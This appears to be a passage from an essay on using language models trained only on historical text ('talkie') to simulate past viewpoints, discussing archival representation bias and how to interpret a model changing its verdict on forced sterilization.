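Published text does not represent the population evenly. Owain Evans, an AI researcher who proposed such models in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, expected some groups to be much better represented than others in surviving diaries and conversations. Yakura and colleagues note that historical collections overrepresent literate people with ties to institutions. This matters less for studying educated opinion, but it would distort any attempt to have talkie answer from an inmate's perspective. Inmates published almost nothing, so its answers would be based largely on what doctors wrote about them. Training may also blend writers who disagreed into a single typical voice, and a thousand answers from one model can't be treated as a survey of a thousand physicians.

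A model changing its answer also differs from a person changing their mind. Talkie has no patients, colleagues or reputation to lose, and it starts each new conversation with no memory of the argument that changed its answer. It produces likely continuations of a text, and what is likely may depend on the kind of text. The same facts might change talkie's verdict in a moral tale, where sinners usually repent, but not in a printed debate, where speakers rarely concede. Researchers could check this by presenting the facts in both forms.

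A change that survived these checks would be evidence that the moral ideas in the period's writing gave enough reason to reject forced sterilization once the facts were right. It would be harder to interpret the result if talkie's answer did not change, because the physician might have understood an argument that talkie could not process.
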